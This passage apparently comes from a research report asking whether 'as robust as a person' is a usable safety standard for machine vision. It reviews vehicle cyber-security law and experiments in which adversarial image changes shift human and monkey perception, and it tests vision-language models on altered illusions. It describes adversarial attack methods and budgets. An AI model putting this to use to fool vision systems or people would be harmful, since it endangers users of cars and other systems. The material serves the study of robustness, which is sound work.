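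The vehicle rules include *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), on cyber security. It has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024, and to new types of vehicle in Great Britain since June 2026, according to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from a car security company. A manufacturer must assess every risk to the vehicle, including a long list of threats in an annex, and take proportionate measures against them. The approval authority checks the documents and tests some of the measures itself, concentrating on the highest risks. The manufacturer must then watch for new attacks and report at least once a year on whether its defences still work. A benchmark based on human performance has no equivalent of this monitoring and reporting duty, although people's eyesight doesn't change to keep up with attackers' new methods.

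One threat the regulation lists is that somebody tricks a vehicle's owner, operator or maintenance engineer into loading malicious software. The regulation requires manufacturers to give each of these people only the access they need, regardless of how easily they are fooled. OpenAI recommends a similar limit for agents.

Compliance with either law is hard to measure. "Appropriate", "proportionate" and "as resilient as possible" are no more precise than "competent and careful". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in Article 15 and aims to inform the technical standards and measurement methods that the article will need. The Act requires the Commission to encourage the development of such methods. Until they exist, a court would have little basis for deciding how much resilience was appropriate, whereas it could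 ask witnesses what a careful driver would have done.

Regulation 155 also shows how a list of threats can miss an attack, because no item mentions projected images. The closest items are interference with wireless systems or sensors, and physical tampering with the information a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet near the gearbox. Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", which could include a projector beside the road. But the regulation defines cyber security as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, so a manufacturer could argue that light on a road surface falls outside it. The careful-driver standard requires a car to ignore a stop sign in an advertisement whether or not any regulator anticipated that attack.

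## Whether small image changes can fool people

"As robust as a person" would be a clear and very demanding standard if altered images could not fool people. Published experiments seem to conflict on whether they can. In one, computed changes to images shifted about 90% of people's answers, while Wichmann and Geirhos hold that no true adversarial example for people is known. Most of the conflict disappears when the changes are measured on the same scale.

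### Pictures seen for a fifteenth of a second

Elsayed and colleagues ran the first thorough test, in which people saw a picture for 63 to 71 milliseconds and pressed one of two buttons. The researchers designed the image changes to fool ten neural networks, hoping that changes that fooled all ten would also fool a person. They put a filter in front of each network that blurs a picture towards its edges, much as the eye does. They changed each pixel value by at most 32 on the 0 to 255 scale (an L-infinity limit of 32), which is enough for people to notice on a screen.

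Each session used one pair of categories: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. People made more mistakes on the attacked pictures than on the control pictures, which had the same change added upside down. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which republished the results alongside new experiments, puts the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). Most people, but not all, did worse on the attacked pictures than on the controls: 22 of the 35 who sorted cats from dogs, 16 of 24 with spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 with the vegetables.

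Elsayed's team also ran trials in which both answer choices were wrong. For example, people had to answer "cat" or "dog" for a photograph of an aeroplane that the team had changed, with a slightly larger budget of 40, so that the networks would call it a dog. With all three pairs of categories, people chose the attacker's category significantly more than half the time, so the changes steered people's answers as well as degrading the pictures. The bias was significant among the quicker answers but not among the slowest.

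Wichmann and Geirhos accept that these changes are more than noise to a human viewer, but deny that the pictures are adversarial examples for people. Participants had so little time that they got about a quarter of the unaltered pictures wrong. They chose only between similar things, such as two vegetables, and the pictures were large enough to extend into peripheral vision, where eyesight is poor. Such an experiment can detect a small effect, but it can't show that a small change would make someone mistake a clearly visible banana for a crocodile.

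Elsayed and colleagues report that their pictures generally didn't fool people who had unlimited time, and they offer two explanations. More time lets the brain use its many feedback connections, which may correct the mistake. Or people with unlimited time may be just as vulnerable, but to different changes from the ones that fool networks without such connections.

Veerabadran's team later repeated the cat and dog test without a time limit. People got 13.5% of the attacked pictures wrong and 8.9% of the controls. The team suspects the changes covered up details people needed to tell the animals apart, which might also explain part of the original result.

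### Guessing what a machine saw

People can sometimes tell what an altered picture looks like to a machine without being fooled themselves. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to match images with the labels machines gave them. The images included handwritten digits, photographs, 3D objects and patterns resembling television static. People reliably agreed with the machines, and the researchers concluded that human intuition is a good guide to how a machine will classify an image, even one designed to fool it.

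Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that the agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and between images. They thought participants were making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of possible answers. In five further experiments, they varied the images, the answer choices and the method of attack. Agreement fell almost to chance once they controlled for these factors.

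This dispute has little bearing on human robustness, because people who correctly guess that a machine would label a patch of static a robin don't themselves see a robin.

### Choosing between two nearly identical pictures

Veerabadran and colleagues wanted to study much smaller changes and to let people look for as long as they liked. Under those conditions, a person shown one slightly altered picture will name its original subject, so the researchers showed two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. Both versions had the same original subject, so it couldn't determine the answer.

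They ran this test in three forms, with nearly 400 people in each and budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 on the 0 to 255 scale:

- Both pictures showed a cat. One carried a change that made networks more confident of "cat" and the other a change that made them less confident. People might have been responding only to a sharper or blurrier picture.
- Both pictures showed something else. One carried a change towards "cat" and the other the same change flipped left to right. This controlled for the size of the change, but one picture could still look more distorted than the other.
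- Both pictures showed something else, such as an omelette. One carried a change towards "cat" and the other a change towards "truck". In some blocks of trials people chose the more cat-like picture, and in others the more truck-like one.

The last form is the most convincing because people gave different answers about the same two pictures depending on the question. A general preference for the sharper or less distorted picture can't explain that.

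In all three forms, people agreed with the networks' answer more often than chance, by an average of 3 to 5 percentage points in the first form and 5 to 7 in the other two. The effect grew with the budget but was reliable even at the smallest one. In the omelette test with a budget of 2, people picked the predicted picture 52% of the time. Under the same conditions, a network not used to compute the changes picked it 85.3% of the time.

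If the rest of the answers were random guesses, 52% means the change decided 4% of people's choices. For the network, the share is about 71%.

The study doesn't show that people misidentified anything. Neither omelette is a cat, so choosing the more cat-like one isn't a mistake. When the researchers showed single pictures and asked what was in them, people made relatively few errors even at a budget of 16.

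A slight shift in people's choices could still matter if it affected enough people. If a million people choose between two options they like equally, moving the split from 50% to 52% changes 20,000 choices. Elsayed's and Veerabadran's teams both suggest that someone might alter a politician's photograph to make the person look more or less trustworthy, though neither team tested this.

### Changes that moved nine answers in ten

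Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found far larger effects in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They recruited 119 people online and showed each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no pattern afterwards to interrupt processing. People then chose among nine kinds of animal, with no time limit. Random guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

The researchers computed the changes on four versions of ResNet-50, one ordinary and three adversarially trained with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. For each starting photograph, they made one untargeted change, meant to produce any wrong answer, and eight targeted ones, every one meant to produce a particular animal.

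The ordinary network's changes had almost no effect on people. But when the changes came from the network trained at a budget of 3 and had an L2 size of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. Targeted changes of the same size led people to choose the attacker's animal 60% of the time. The starting picture didn't have to show one of the nine animals. The success rate was 55% with assorted photographs from the internet and social media, and 70% with pure noise.

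The untargeted effect was about the same whether people saw the images for 100 milliseconds or 800, whereas the effect that Elsayed and colleagues found largely depended on people being rushed.

The researchers also compared people with a second network, which was of the same type as the one used to compute the changes but trained separately. The changes had to be about twice as large to make people answer wrongly at the same rate as this network. This comparison is fairer than most because the attacker had no access to the internals of either the people or the second network. It may still overstate people's relative robustness, since the attack was computed on a close relative of the second network.

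### Putting the budgets on one scale

Wichmann and Geirhos's crocodile conjecture holds that no change with an L-infinity size of 0.01 or less can make people see a crocodile in the photograph of bananas that fooled ResNet-50. Comparing this with an L2 size of 30 requires a common scale, and both papers measure colour values from 0 to 1. If the scale were 0 to 255, an L2 size of 30 would come to less than a tenth of one brightness step per value, too little for an ordinary screen to display.

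An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If none of them changes by more than ε, the sum of the squared changes is at most 150,528 × ε², so

L2 size ≤ ε × √150,528 ≈ 388ε.

With ε at 0.01, the L2 size of the change can be at most 3.9. An L2 size of 30, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by 30/388, or about 0.077. That is nearly 20 steps on the 0 to 255 scale and almost eight times the conjecture's limit. If the change is uneven, some values will change even more.

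| Change to the image | Largest change to any value (0 to 1 scale) | L2 size at 224 × 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Veerabadran and colleagues, smallest budget | 0.008 | at most 3.0 |
| Crocodile conjecture | 0.010 | at most 3.9 |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, largest budget | 0.063 | at most 24.3 |
| Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, main result | no separate limit | 30 |
| Elsayed and colleagues, main test | 0.125 | at most 48.7 |

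The L2 size also depends on the number of pixels. The pictures in Veerabadran's paired tests were slightly larger than 224 by 224, so the table gives the L2 size that the same change per value would have at 224 by 224.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo report the smallest targeted image change that led people to choose the attacker's animal more than 10% of the time. With their most effective network, that change had an L2 size of about 9. The figure is approximate, because the same ranking gives 47 and 196 for two weaker methods, although the paper describes the search as ending at 30. If the figure is accurate, people chose the attacker's animal less than 10% of the time at an L2 size of 3.9, the largest change the conjecture allows.

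The result at 30 therefore doesn't contradict the conjecture. Changes several times larger than the conjecture allows can redirect most people's answers, but nobody has shown that changes within its limit can. The smallest changes in Veerabadran's study were within that limit, though, and they still shifted people's choices by two percentage points.

What "human-level" means in a safety standard therefore depends on how much the attacker may change the image. The common test limit of 4/255 corresponds to an L2 size of at most 6.1. At that size, people gave the attacker's chosen answer fewer than one time in ten, so requiring a machine to keep its answer is close to requiring what people do. At an L2 size of 30, people mostly change their answers, so the same requirement would be stricter than human-level.

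### A fooled person or a different picture

If the allowed change is large enough, an attacker can replace the bananas with a photograph of a crocodile, and people who answer "crocodile" are right. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing that changes with an L2 size above 20 are enough to paste in another object and so change people's answers. The paper makes this point about Elsayed's experiment, but it also applies to an L2 size of 30.

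According to the web page that accompanies *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, two natural photographs typically differ by an L2 distance of about 130. Squared differences add up across the image, so a budget of 30 is enough to paste over roughly (30/130)², or 5%, of a typical picture. That is a patch of about 52 by 52 pixels, which is large enough to show a small frog.

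But the perturbation budget alone doesn't explain the result. The adversarially trained network used it much more efficiently than image blending or random noise does. The same budget allows blending in about 23% of another photograph, but when Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo tried such blends with pictures of the target animal, people didn't choose that animal more often. Random noise of the same size also does little harm. According to the supplement to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, the conference version of the study, noise begins to impair people at a size of about 30.

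It is unclear whether the network's changes deceive people or add a recognisable new animal to the picture. The effect is steady across viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, which suggests that at least some changes do add an animal, because an illusion that depends on a brief glimpse should weaken when people look for longer. Elsayed and colleagues assume that a small change doesn't alter what a picture shows, but this is a much less safe assumption for changes that still affect people after nearly a second of viewing.

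Smaller changes to an image can still fool people. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks on a network designed to resist them, with the change to each pixel value limited to 8/255 of its range. The successful attacks sometimes changed what people saw too. After one attack, both the network and most human viewers classified a picture of a house as a road.

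### Why measured human error is a minimum

In each of these experiments, the researchers attacked one or more networks and then showed the result to people. If h(δ) is the share of people who give a wrong answer after a change δ, then

h(δ found on a network) ≤ the largest h(δ) within the budget.

The experiments measure how much people are affected by image changes that a network found. This equals people's actual vulnerability only if the network happened to find the worst possible change for people.

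How much a small image change affects people's answers depends heavily on the network used to design it. At an L2 budget of 30, tests with only ordinary networks would have suggested that people were practically immune. With the same budget and the same kind of photograph, adversarially trained networks changed 90% of answers. Nobody knows how close this is to the largest effect possible. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo call their figures lower bounds and expect that there are networks that match human behaviour more closely.

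Veerabadran and colleagues found a smaller difference between convolutional networks and vision transformers. When people had to choose which of two altered pictures looked more like a cat, they picked the one altered using a transformer more often than the one altered using a convolutional network. The transformers' changes tended to follow the edges of objects, and people are sensitive to edges.

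Individual people may also have weaknesses that no network shares. The experiment by Reznik and colleagues, which used pictures that make robust networks disagree, shows how such weaknesses can stay hidden in networks. Each of the four networks agreed with people only 49–51% of the time on pictures aimed at that network, which is about chance. Agreement was 65–72% on pictures aimed at the other three. Each network therefore had weaknesses that appeared only on pictures aimed at it.

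Nobody has targeted an individual person in this way. Reznik and colleagues accept that people might have similar blind spots, and note that these would be hard to find experimentally. Their work is only loosely comparable, because it used pictures from an image generator rather than slightly altered photographs.

The experiments give only a lower bound on human vulnerability, so people might be barely more vulnerable than measured, or far more so. A standard based on measured human error would probably be somewhat stricter than the true human level. That errs on the side of safety, but a machine could fail the standard and still be harder to fool than a person facing an equally good attack.

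### Image changes aimed at monkey neurons

Researchers can get closer to a direct attack by recording from a brain. Guo and colleagues placed electrodes in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that helps recognise objects. They trained a network to predict how 21 recording sites would respond to pictures, used it to compute changes to the pictures, and showed the monkey each changed picture for 100 milliseconds. They repeated this over six days, retraining the network each night on that day's recordings.

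The feedback made the attack much stronger. Between the second and sixth days, as the training data grew from 20,000 samples to 100,000, the effect of a change with an L2 size of 1 increased 2.7 times. A change of that size is smaller than turning a single pixel from black to white, which has an L2 size of √3, or 1.73. When Guo's team briefly showed people two pictures and asked whether they were identical, people noticed a change of this size 51% of the time, barely better than guessing.

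The researchers measured the sensitivity of neurons and network units by dividing the largest shift they could cause in each one's response by how much that response normally varies between pictures. The monkey's recording sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The comparison favoured the monkey, because the researchers had full access to the networks but only an approximate model of the neurons.

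Most sites respond strongly to some categories and weakly to others, and small changes could also reverse a site's apparent preference. At one site, a change with an L2 size of 2.5 made pictures of dogs, to which it normally responded weakly, produce as strong a response as its preferred category. The average size needed across sites was 4.0, close to the upper limit in the crocodile conjecture. At a size of 10, the altered pictures produced about 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the sites' preferred categories.

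Guo and colleagues found it paradoxical that the vision of monkeys and people seems so robust when its neurons are so easy to disturb. They suggested that recognition might be less robust than it seems, or that the brain might correct the errors by combining many neurons. Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, answered that there is no paradox, because robust units are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust system. They assumed that the altered pictures hadn't fooled the monkey, in which case the brain can't be relying on a few specialised neurons to identify objects.

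The human results support Lonnqvist's team on this point. An image change with an L2 size of 4 is enough to reverse a typical neural site's preference in the monkey, but changes of that size hardly affected which animal people chose. However, the two sets of changes were designed for different purposes, and nobody has checked whether the images that disturbed the monkey's neurons also altered what it recognised.

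More recent work shows that this control can be precise. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) recorded from groups of about ten neural sites in three monkeys and tried to alter pictures so that they raised activity at chosen sites without disturbing the rest. The intended effect was 2.6 times as large as the side effects for individual pictures, and 4.9 times as large when averaged over many pictures. A series of altered pictures also produced a pattern of activity that spelled a recognisable MIT logo when plotted.

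The altered pictures looked almost the same as the originals to the naked eye. The researchers suggest that many different patterns of neural activity may correspond to the same experience, so strong control over these neurons may give little control over what an animal sees. They left tests of perception to later work.

The experiment also suggests a practical limit on attackers. The team's model predicted that no single change would work on every picture, so the team had to compute a new change for each one. An attacker can easily do this in advance for a photograph posted online. To control what somebody sees while looking around a room, the attacker would have to predict each view and alter it in time, perhaps through augmented-reality glasses.

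Their attack also had consistently smaller effects on the monkeys than the model predicted, as the lower-bound argument implies it would. The researchers then used units from their own model to simulate a monkey whose workings they knew exactly, and fitted a new model to its responses. Even with as much data as all of ImageNet, the attack was only a fifth as efficient as the fitted model predicted. An attacker who has to model a brain from its responses may therefore miss most of the effect a white-box attack could have.

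### An experiment that could settle the matter

Wichmann and Geirhos say their conjecture would be false if people chose "crocodile" over "banana" for the altered photograph of bananas. People would have to look straight at the photograph for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds, and no colour value could differ from the original by more than 0.01.

The conditions are fair, but they don't specify how to find the change. If researchers took a change from an existing network and it failed, they would learn little, because changes from ordinary networks also failed at an L2 size of 30 before changes from adversarially trained networks succeeded. A better test would follow the procedure that Guo and colleagues used with the monkey, which they suggest trying on people's judgements. Researchers would show people altered pictures, train a network to predict their answers, compute new changes on that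 network and repeat until the effect stopped growing.

The main obstacle is the amount of data. Guo's team used about 100,000 samples, each with readings from up to 21 sites. A person pressing one of two buttons provides far less information per picture. At the pace of Elsayed's experiment, a little over three seconds per trial, 100,000 answers would take about 90 hours. Researchers could spread the trials over several hundred people and look for weaknesses they share, as Dezfouli and colleagues did with simple choices. To find weaknesses peculiar to one person, they would need that person to complete all the trials.

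At 0.01, almost everyone would start out answering "banana", so the best first measure would be a small shift, such as slower answers or less confidence. People also occasionally press the wrong button. In Guo's detection test, they were right only 97.4% of the time even when the two pictures were obviously different. The experiment would therefore need control pictures with the same change flipped, to separate a real effect from accidental errors.

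The researchers should also raise the budget in steps from 0.01 to the equivalent of an L2 size of 30, and ask a separate group to describe each picture in their own words with unlimited time. If that group also describes a crocodile, the change has altered what the picture shows. If they describe bananas while the first group answers "crocodile", the change has fooled people. One picture that fooled people at 0.01, and did so again with new volunteers, would refute the conjecture. Failure to find one would support the conjecture only if the search had found changes that fooled people at the larger budgets.

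## Whether machines and people share illusions

Experiments with altered photographs test whether people share a weakness found in machines. In studies of illusions, researchers instead take a picture that people misjudge and test whether a machine misjudges it too. If it does, an engineer has to decide whether to remove the error. The decision depends partly on why people make the error, because some illusions may be side effects of a rule that makes vision more accurate overall.

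### Illusions as good guesses

Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, argued that illusions of movement can result from making the best estimate from uncertain measurements. They modelled an observer whose measurements of speed contain random noise and who expects slow movements to be more common than fast ones. The observer combines the two using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. When a pattern has low contrast, the measurement is less informative, so the expectation counts for more and the pattern seems slower than it is. People make the same mistake, which may be why drivers tend to speed up in fog.

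A small example shows what the observer gains. Suppose objects move left or right at velocities that average zero, with a variance (average squared distance from the mean) of 4. Each measurement adds noise, also with a variance of 4. If both follow a bell curve, the best estimate gives the measurement a weight of

w = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance) = 4 / (4 + 4) = 1/2.

The estimate lies halfway between the expectation and the measurement, so a measured velocity of 6 becomes an estimate of 3. Halving every measurement also reduces the variance of the noise from 4 to 1. For an object with true velocity v, the average squared error is therefore

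(v/2)² + 1.

Across all objects v² averages 4, so the overall error is 1 + 1 = 2. An observer who took every measurement at face value would have an error of 4.

The estimate is biased for unusual objects. At a velocity of 6, its average squared error is 10, compared with 4 for the measurement alone. The estimate is more accurate than the measurement at speeds below about 3.5, which covers roughly 92% of objects, and less accurate above that. Removing the bias would double the average error, but keeping it would let an attacker exploit the system by choosing a fast object every time.

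The amount of bias worth accepting also depends on the sensor. If fog raises the noise variance to 12, the weight on the measurement falls to a quarter, and an object moving at 6 appears, on average, to move at 1.5. With a radar whose noise variance is 0.25, the weight is 0.94 and the same object appears to move at about 5.6. There is therefore little reason for a machine with better sensors than human eyes to share this illusion.

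The theory also explains how people perceive direction. People see a thin, faint rhombus moving sideways as moving diagonally, but they see a fat one as moving sideways. Weiss and colleagues' model reproduces both effects with a single adjustable number. Geisler, a perception researcher, wrote in a commentary on the study that human vision may be closer to optimal than scientists once believed. But the researchers had no direct evidence that people expect slow movement, and they set the adjustable number by hand for each experiment.

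Other illusions may have different causes. In the "rotating snakes" illusion, patterned rings in a still picture seem to turn. Bach and Atala-Gérard (2020), in *The Rotating Snakes Illusion Is a Straightforward Consequence of Nonlinearity*, reproduced the effect with standard motion detectors whose output levels off when the signal is strong. Their model does not weigh evidence against expectation. If the model is right, the illusion is a side effect of how the detectors work, and a machine built differently would lose nothing by lacking it.

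### Networks trained on ordinary scenes

Some networks make the same mistakes as people without having been trained on illusions. In *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018) used PredNet, a network that learns to predict the next frame of a video. They trained it on about 530,000 frames from cameras that visitors to Disney World wore on their caps. Then they gave it 20 identical copies of the rotating snakes, a still image whose rings seem to turn. They had it predict the frames that should follow and measured the movement between them. The rings turned in the direction people see, but they didn't turn when the network was given a rearranged version that looks still to people. The researchers warned that such a misperception could be fatal in some applications.

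Whether PredNet predicts illusory motion depends heavily on chance. *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks* (Kirubeswaran and Storrs, 2023) tested ten new copies of the network, trained on the same footage but from different random starting values. Four predicted rotation in the direction people see, one predicted the opposite, and five predicted weak rotation or none. None predicted rotation for a greyscale version of the illusion, though people see it rotate. A safety test of one trained network may therefore reveal little about the next version, even if the developer changes only the random starting values.

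Networks built to measure motion mostly do not reproduce the Rotating Snakes illusion. *Rotating Snakes Illusion Reveals Limitations of Visual-Motion Models* (Rosario, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested seven types, and none reproduced the continuous rotation people see, although most correctly tracked real rotation. In a larger test, *Neural networks reveal candidate computational mechanisms underlying anomalous motion illusions* (Cheng, Rosario and colleagues, 2026) found a partial match in one model inspired by the brain's motion pathway. Simpler motion detectors accounted well for a different illusion, the Ouchi pattern, in which a disc seems to slide against its background. The researchers treat the mismatches as shortcomings because they want to explain human vision, but not detecting movement in a still picture is an advantage for a car's camera.

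Results for brightness and colour illusions are similarly mixed. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Deceived by Visual Illusions*, Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2018) trained three small networks on photographs, one to remove noise, one to remove blur and one to correct the colour of the lighting. They then gave the networks five greyscale pictures that produce brightness illusions. In most of them, identical grey patches look different to people because of their surroundings. The outputs of the noise and blur networks shifted in the same direction as human perception for four of the five pictures, and those of the lighting network did so for three.

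The follow-up, *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues, 2019), compared networks with people more closely and found a weaker resemblance. Simple networks again matched people in about 80% of cases. But the researchers also looked for the colour that, on a neutral background, produced the same response as a test patch on a coloured one. A coloured background shifts the patch's apparent colour away from the background's colour for people, but shifted it towards the background's colour for the small networks. A much deeper network, with 17 layers, left the pictures almost unchanged and showed hardly any illusion. The Bayesian account would predict roughly this for a system that can recover the original image without relying much on the surroundings, though the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

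These studies also give regulators a reason not to infer from a shared illusion that a machine sees as people do and will cope with whatever people cope with. PredNet and the photo-repair networks matched people on the famous picture but differed from them on close variants of it.

### Repeating what people say about a famous picture

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, can also produce human-looking answers by drawing on their training data, which includes the classic illusions and explanations of them. A model that answers that two lines are equal may have compared them, or it may have recognised the Müller-Lyer figure and repeated the textbook answer.

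Take a version in which the fins make the top line look longer, and ask which line is really longer. Three pictures are enough to tell three kinds of machine apart:

| Picture | Machine that shares the illusion | Machine that measures | Machine that recites the textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal lines, usual fins | Top | Equal | Equal |
| Equal lines, fins swapped | Bottom | Equal | Equal |
| Top line much longer, usual fins | Top | Top | Equal |

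The classic figure can't separate measuring from reciting. Only the last picture does, because there the textbook answer is false.

In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) altered ten illusions so that their appearance was accurate. The altered pictures included lines that looked unequal because they were unequal, and an unambiguous duck. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, the three models that best recognised the real illusions, also reported illusions in most of the altered pictures. When the question began "In the following visual illusion", they reported illusions in nearly all of the altered pictures.

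Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, compared models with 52 people, asking separately how each figure actually was and how it appeared. On real illusions, GPT-4o answered both questions correctly 75% of the time and people 62.5%. The researchers then altered the illusions GPT-4o had got right so that the apparent difference was real. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for only 14% of the altered figures, while people made no errors. It usually described circles of plainly different sizes as equal.

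Newer models had the same problem in early 2026. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 27 illusions and altered each picture so that the correct answer flipped. A model scored only if it correctly answered both a question and its opposite, such as "Are they the same?" and "Are they different?" GPT-5 scored 92% on the originals and 4% on the altered pictures. Its average of 48% alone would have suggested mediocre vision. With the misleading surroundings removed, its score still fell from 97% to 52%, so part of the problem was that it had difficulty seeing the differences. Sun and colleagues attribute GPT-5's failures mainly to memory and those of the Qwen models mainly to weak vision, so developers may need different remedies.

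Models also answer from expectation rather than from the image when no illusion is involved. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on pictures of three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. The models counted the legs correctly for 1% of the birds and 2.5% of the mammals. A good perceptual rule would not cause these errors, because it would use both the expectation and the measurement. In the velocity example, an observer who ignored the measurement and always answered zero would have an average squared error of 4, no better than one who ignored the expectation.

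Total scores on illusion benchmarks can hide these differences. In *Seeing Is Believing?* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people correctly answered 93% of 1,004 questions about illusions and odd pictures, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, correctly answered 69%. But GPT-4 Turbo, which received the questions without the pictures, correctly answered 88% of the questions about motion illusions. Anyone who knows that the pictures in motion illusions are always still can answer these questions without seeing them.

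### The newest test

Watanabe, who led the PredNet study, has since tested two more recent models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026). He drew 300 new pictures of 25 illusions, some with the misleading elements reversed and others with them removed. He also varied the question from "Which line looks longer?" to "Which line is actually longer?", and in one version told the models the true answer before asking how the picture looked. The models gave 460,800 answers.

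When asked about physical fact, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time. Haiku did so 3% of the time when it could reason before answering and 13% when it could not. When the question was about appearance, 71–89% of answers were illusory even after the prompt had stated the truth, just as people still see an illusion after learning the truth.

Memory of the famous pictures explains only some of this. When the misleading elements switched sides, Sonnet's answers usually switched too. With reasoning on and the truth stated, it chose the illusory side in 85% of the answers that named a side. A fixed preference for one side would give 50%. Its answers followed the picture for 16 of the 25 illusions. Among those where they clearly didn't, both models reported a triangle in a version of the Kanizsa figure in which people see none, and movement in an Ouchi pattern without the feature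 that causes the illusion. Even where the answers followed the picture, Watanabe accepts that the models may simply have learned how people describe such figures.

The results on physical fact can't establish that the older failures are gone. Whenever a picture contained the misleading elements, the textbook answer was also the true one. Real differences of 10% appeared only in pictures without those elements, and there Sonnet was right at least 99% of the time. A model that could compare plain lines but gave the textbook answer whenever it saw fins would have done just as well. The experiment did not include Ullman's test, which puts fins and a real difference in the same picture. Watanabe has released the code that draws the figures, so other researchers could adapt it to run that test on current models.

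### Predicting people and measuring the world

Sharing illusions can help a machine that works with people. Shinozaki and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for "the larger red circle" when the two circles are the same size. A machine with the same illusion would pick the circle the person meant. A machine that measured the circles correctly and also predicted how they look to people would pick the same one, so the illusion itself is unnecessary. Similarly, a self-driving car might use the fact that drivers underestimate speed in fog to predict that the car behind will approach too fast, but it should not underestimate speed itself.

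A shared illusion is still an error in a machine that has to measure distance, speed or size. Ullman notes that we may not want a self-driving car to share our misjudgements. Standards based on people can miss such errors. Hu and colleagues' rule, for example, doesn't cover fins that mislead people, so a machine misled by the same fins can still pass.

A standard could therefore test the two abilities separately, checking a machine's measurements against a ruler or radar and its predictions about people against what people report. The measurement test should include pictures that resemble well-known illusions but for which the usual answer is wrong. Otherwise, a machine that has memorised the textbook answers could pass both tests without examining the pictures closely.

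## Whether an answer can be right when people get it wrong

A standard above human level makes sense only if something other than human judgement fixes the correct answer. A ruler can show that everyone who looked at the Müller-Lyer lines misjudged their lengths, and a biopsy can supply the correct answer for a mammogram. Most image recognition has no such independent check. People supply the correct answers for small photographs of animals and vehicles, so if every careful viewer calls a picture a dog, it is unclear how a machine that calls it a horse could be right.

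### A ceiling near 90%

The CIFAR-10 test set contains 10,000 photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten categories such as cat, horse and truck. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained a network that classified 93.68% of them correctly. They then ran AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Under attack, the network got 2,629 pictures wrong, an accuracy of 73.71%, which was a record at the time.

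The team also estimated how much better such networks could become. They trained networks of eight sizes on artificial pictures of varying number and quality, and fitted a formula for the loss under attack. If the artificial pictures were as good as real ones, the formula would be

loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48,

where N is the number of adjustable parameters in the network and D the number of training pictures. A larger network and more pictures shrink the first two terms towards zero, but the 0.48 remains. The team converted loss to accuracy with

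accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss,

which gives a ceiling of about 90%. They also fitted a more complex formula that leaves 0.52 instead of 0.48. With the same conversion, the ceiling would be about 87%, so the 90% is approximate. It is also a long extrapolation. By the team's estimate, reaching human performance would take around 10³⁰ calculations, several hundred million times as many as they used to train their best network.

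### What people saw in the attacked pictures

To find out why there might be a ceiling, three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of the 2,629 pictures that the network got wrong. The people worked at their own pace, and on average they labelled about 1,675 correctly, or 64%. GPT-4 labelled 1,160 correctly, or 44%. The team then assumed that people would be right about every picture that the network got right:

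(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 = 90.46%.

On the same assumption, GPT-4 would score 85.31%.

The people also labelled the original pictures, and their accuracy on the attacked versions was about 25% lower. Most of their errors therefore came from the attack, though some came from the photographs being tiny and blurry.

Some of the attacked pictures no longer showed what their labels said. A horse, for example, now looked like a dog. The team counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid pictures. In about 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. In the rest, people could not clearly make out any object. An attack on a robust network had carried over to people, as had the larger changes that Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo tested.

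Removing the invalid pictures raises the network's accuracy to 7,371/9,273, or 79.49%, without any change to the network.

| Pictures counted | Network | Estimate for people |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 73.71% | 90.46% |
| The 9,273 valid ones | 79.49% | 96.46% |

Removing the invalid images hardly changes the gap between the network and people, which is 16.8 percentage points with them and 17.0 without. These images are a reason not to expect a score of 100%, but they don't explain why the network does worse than people.

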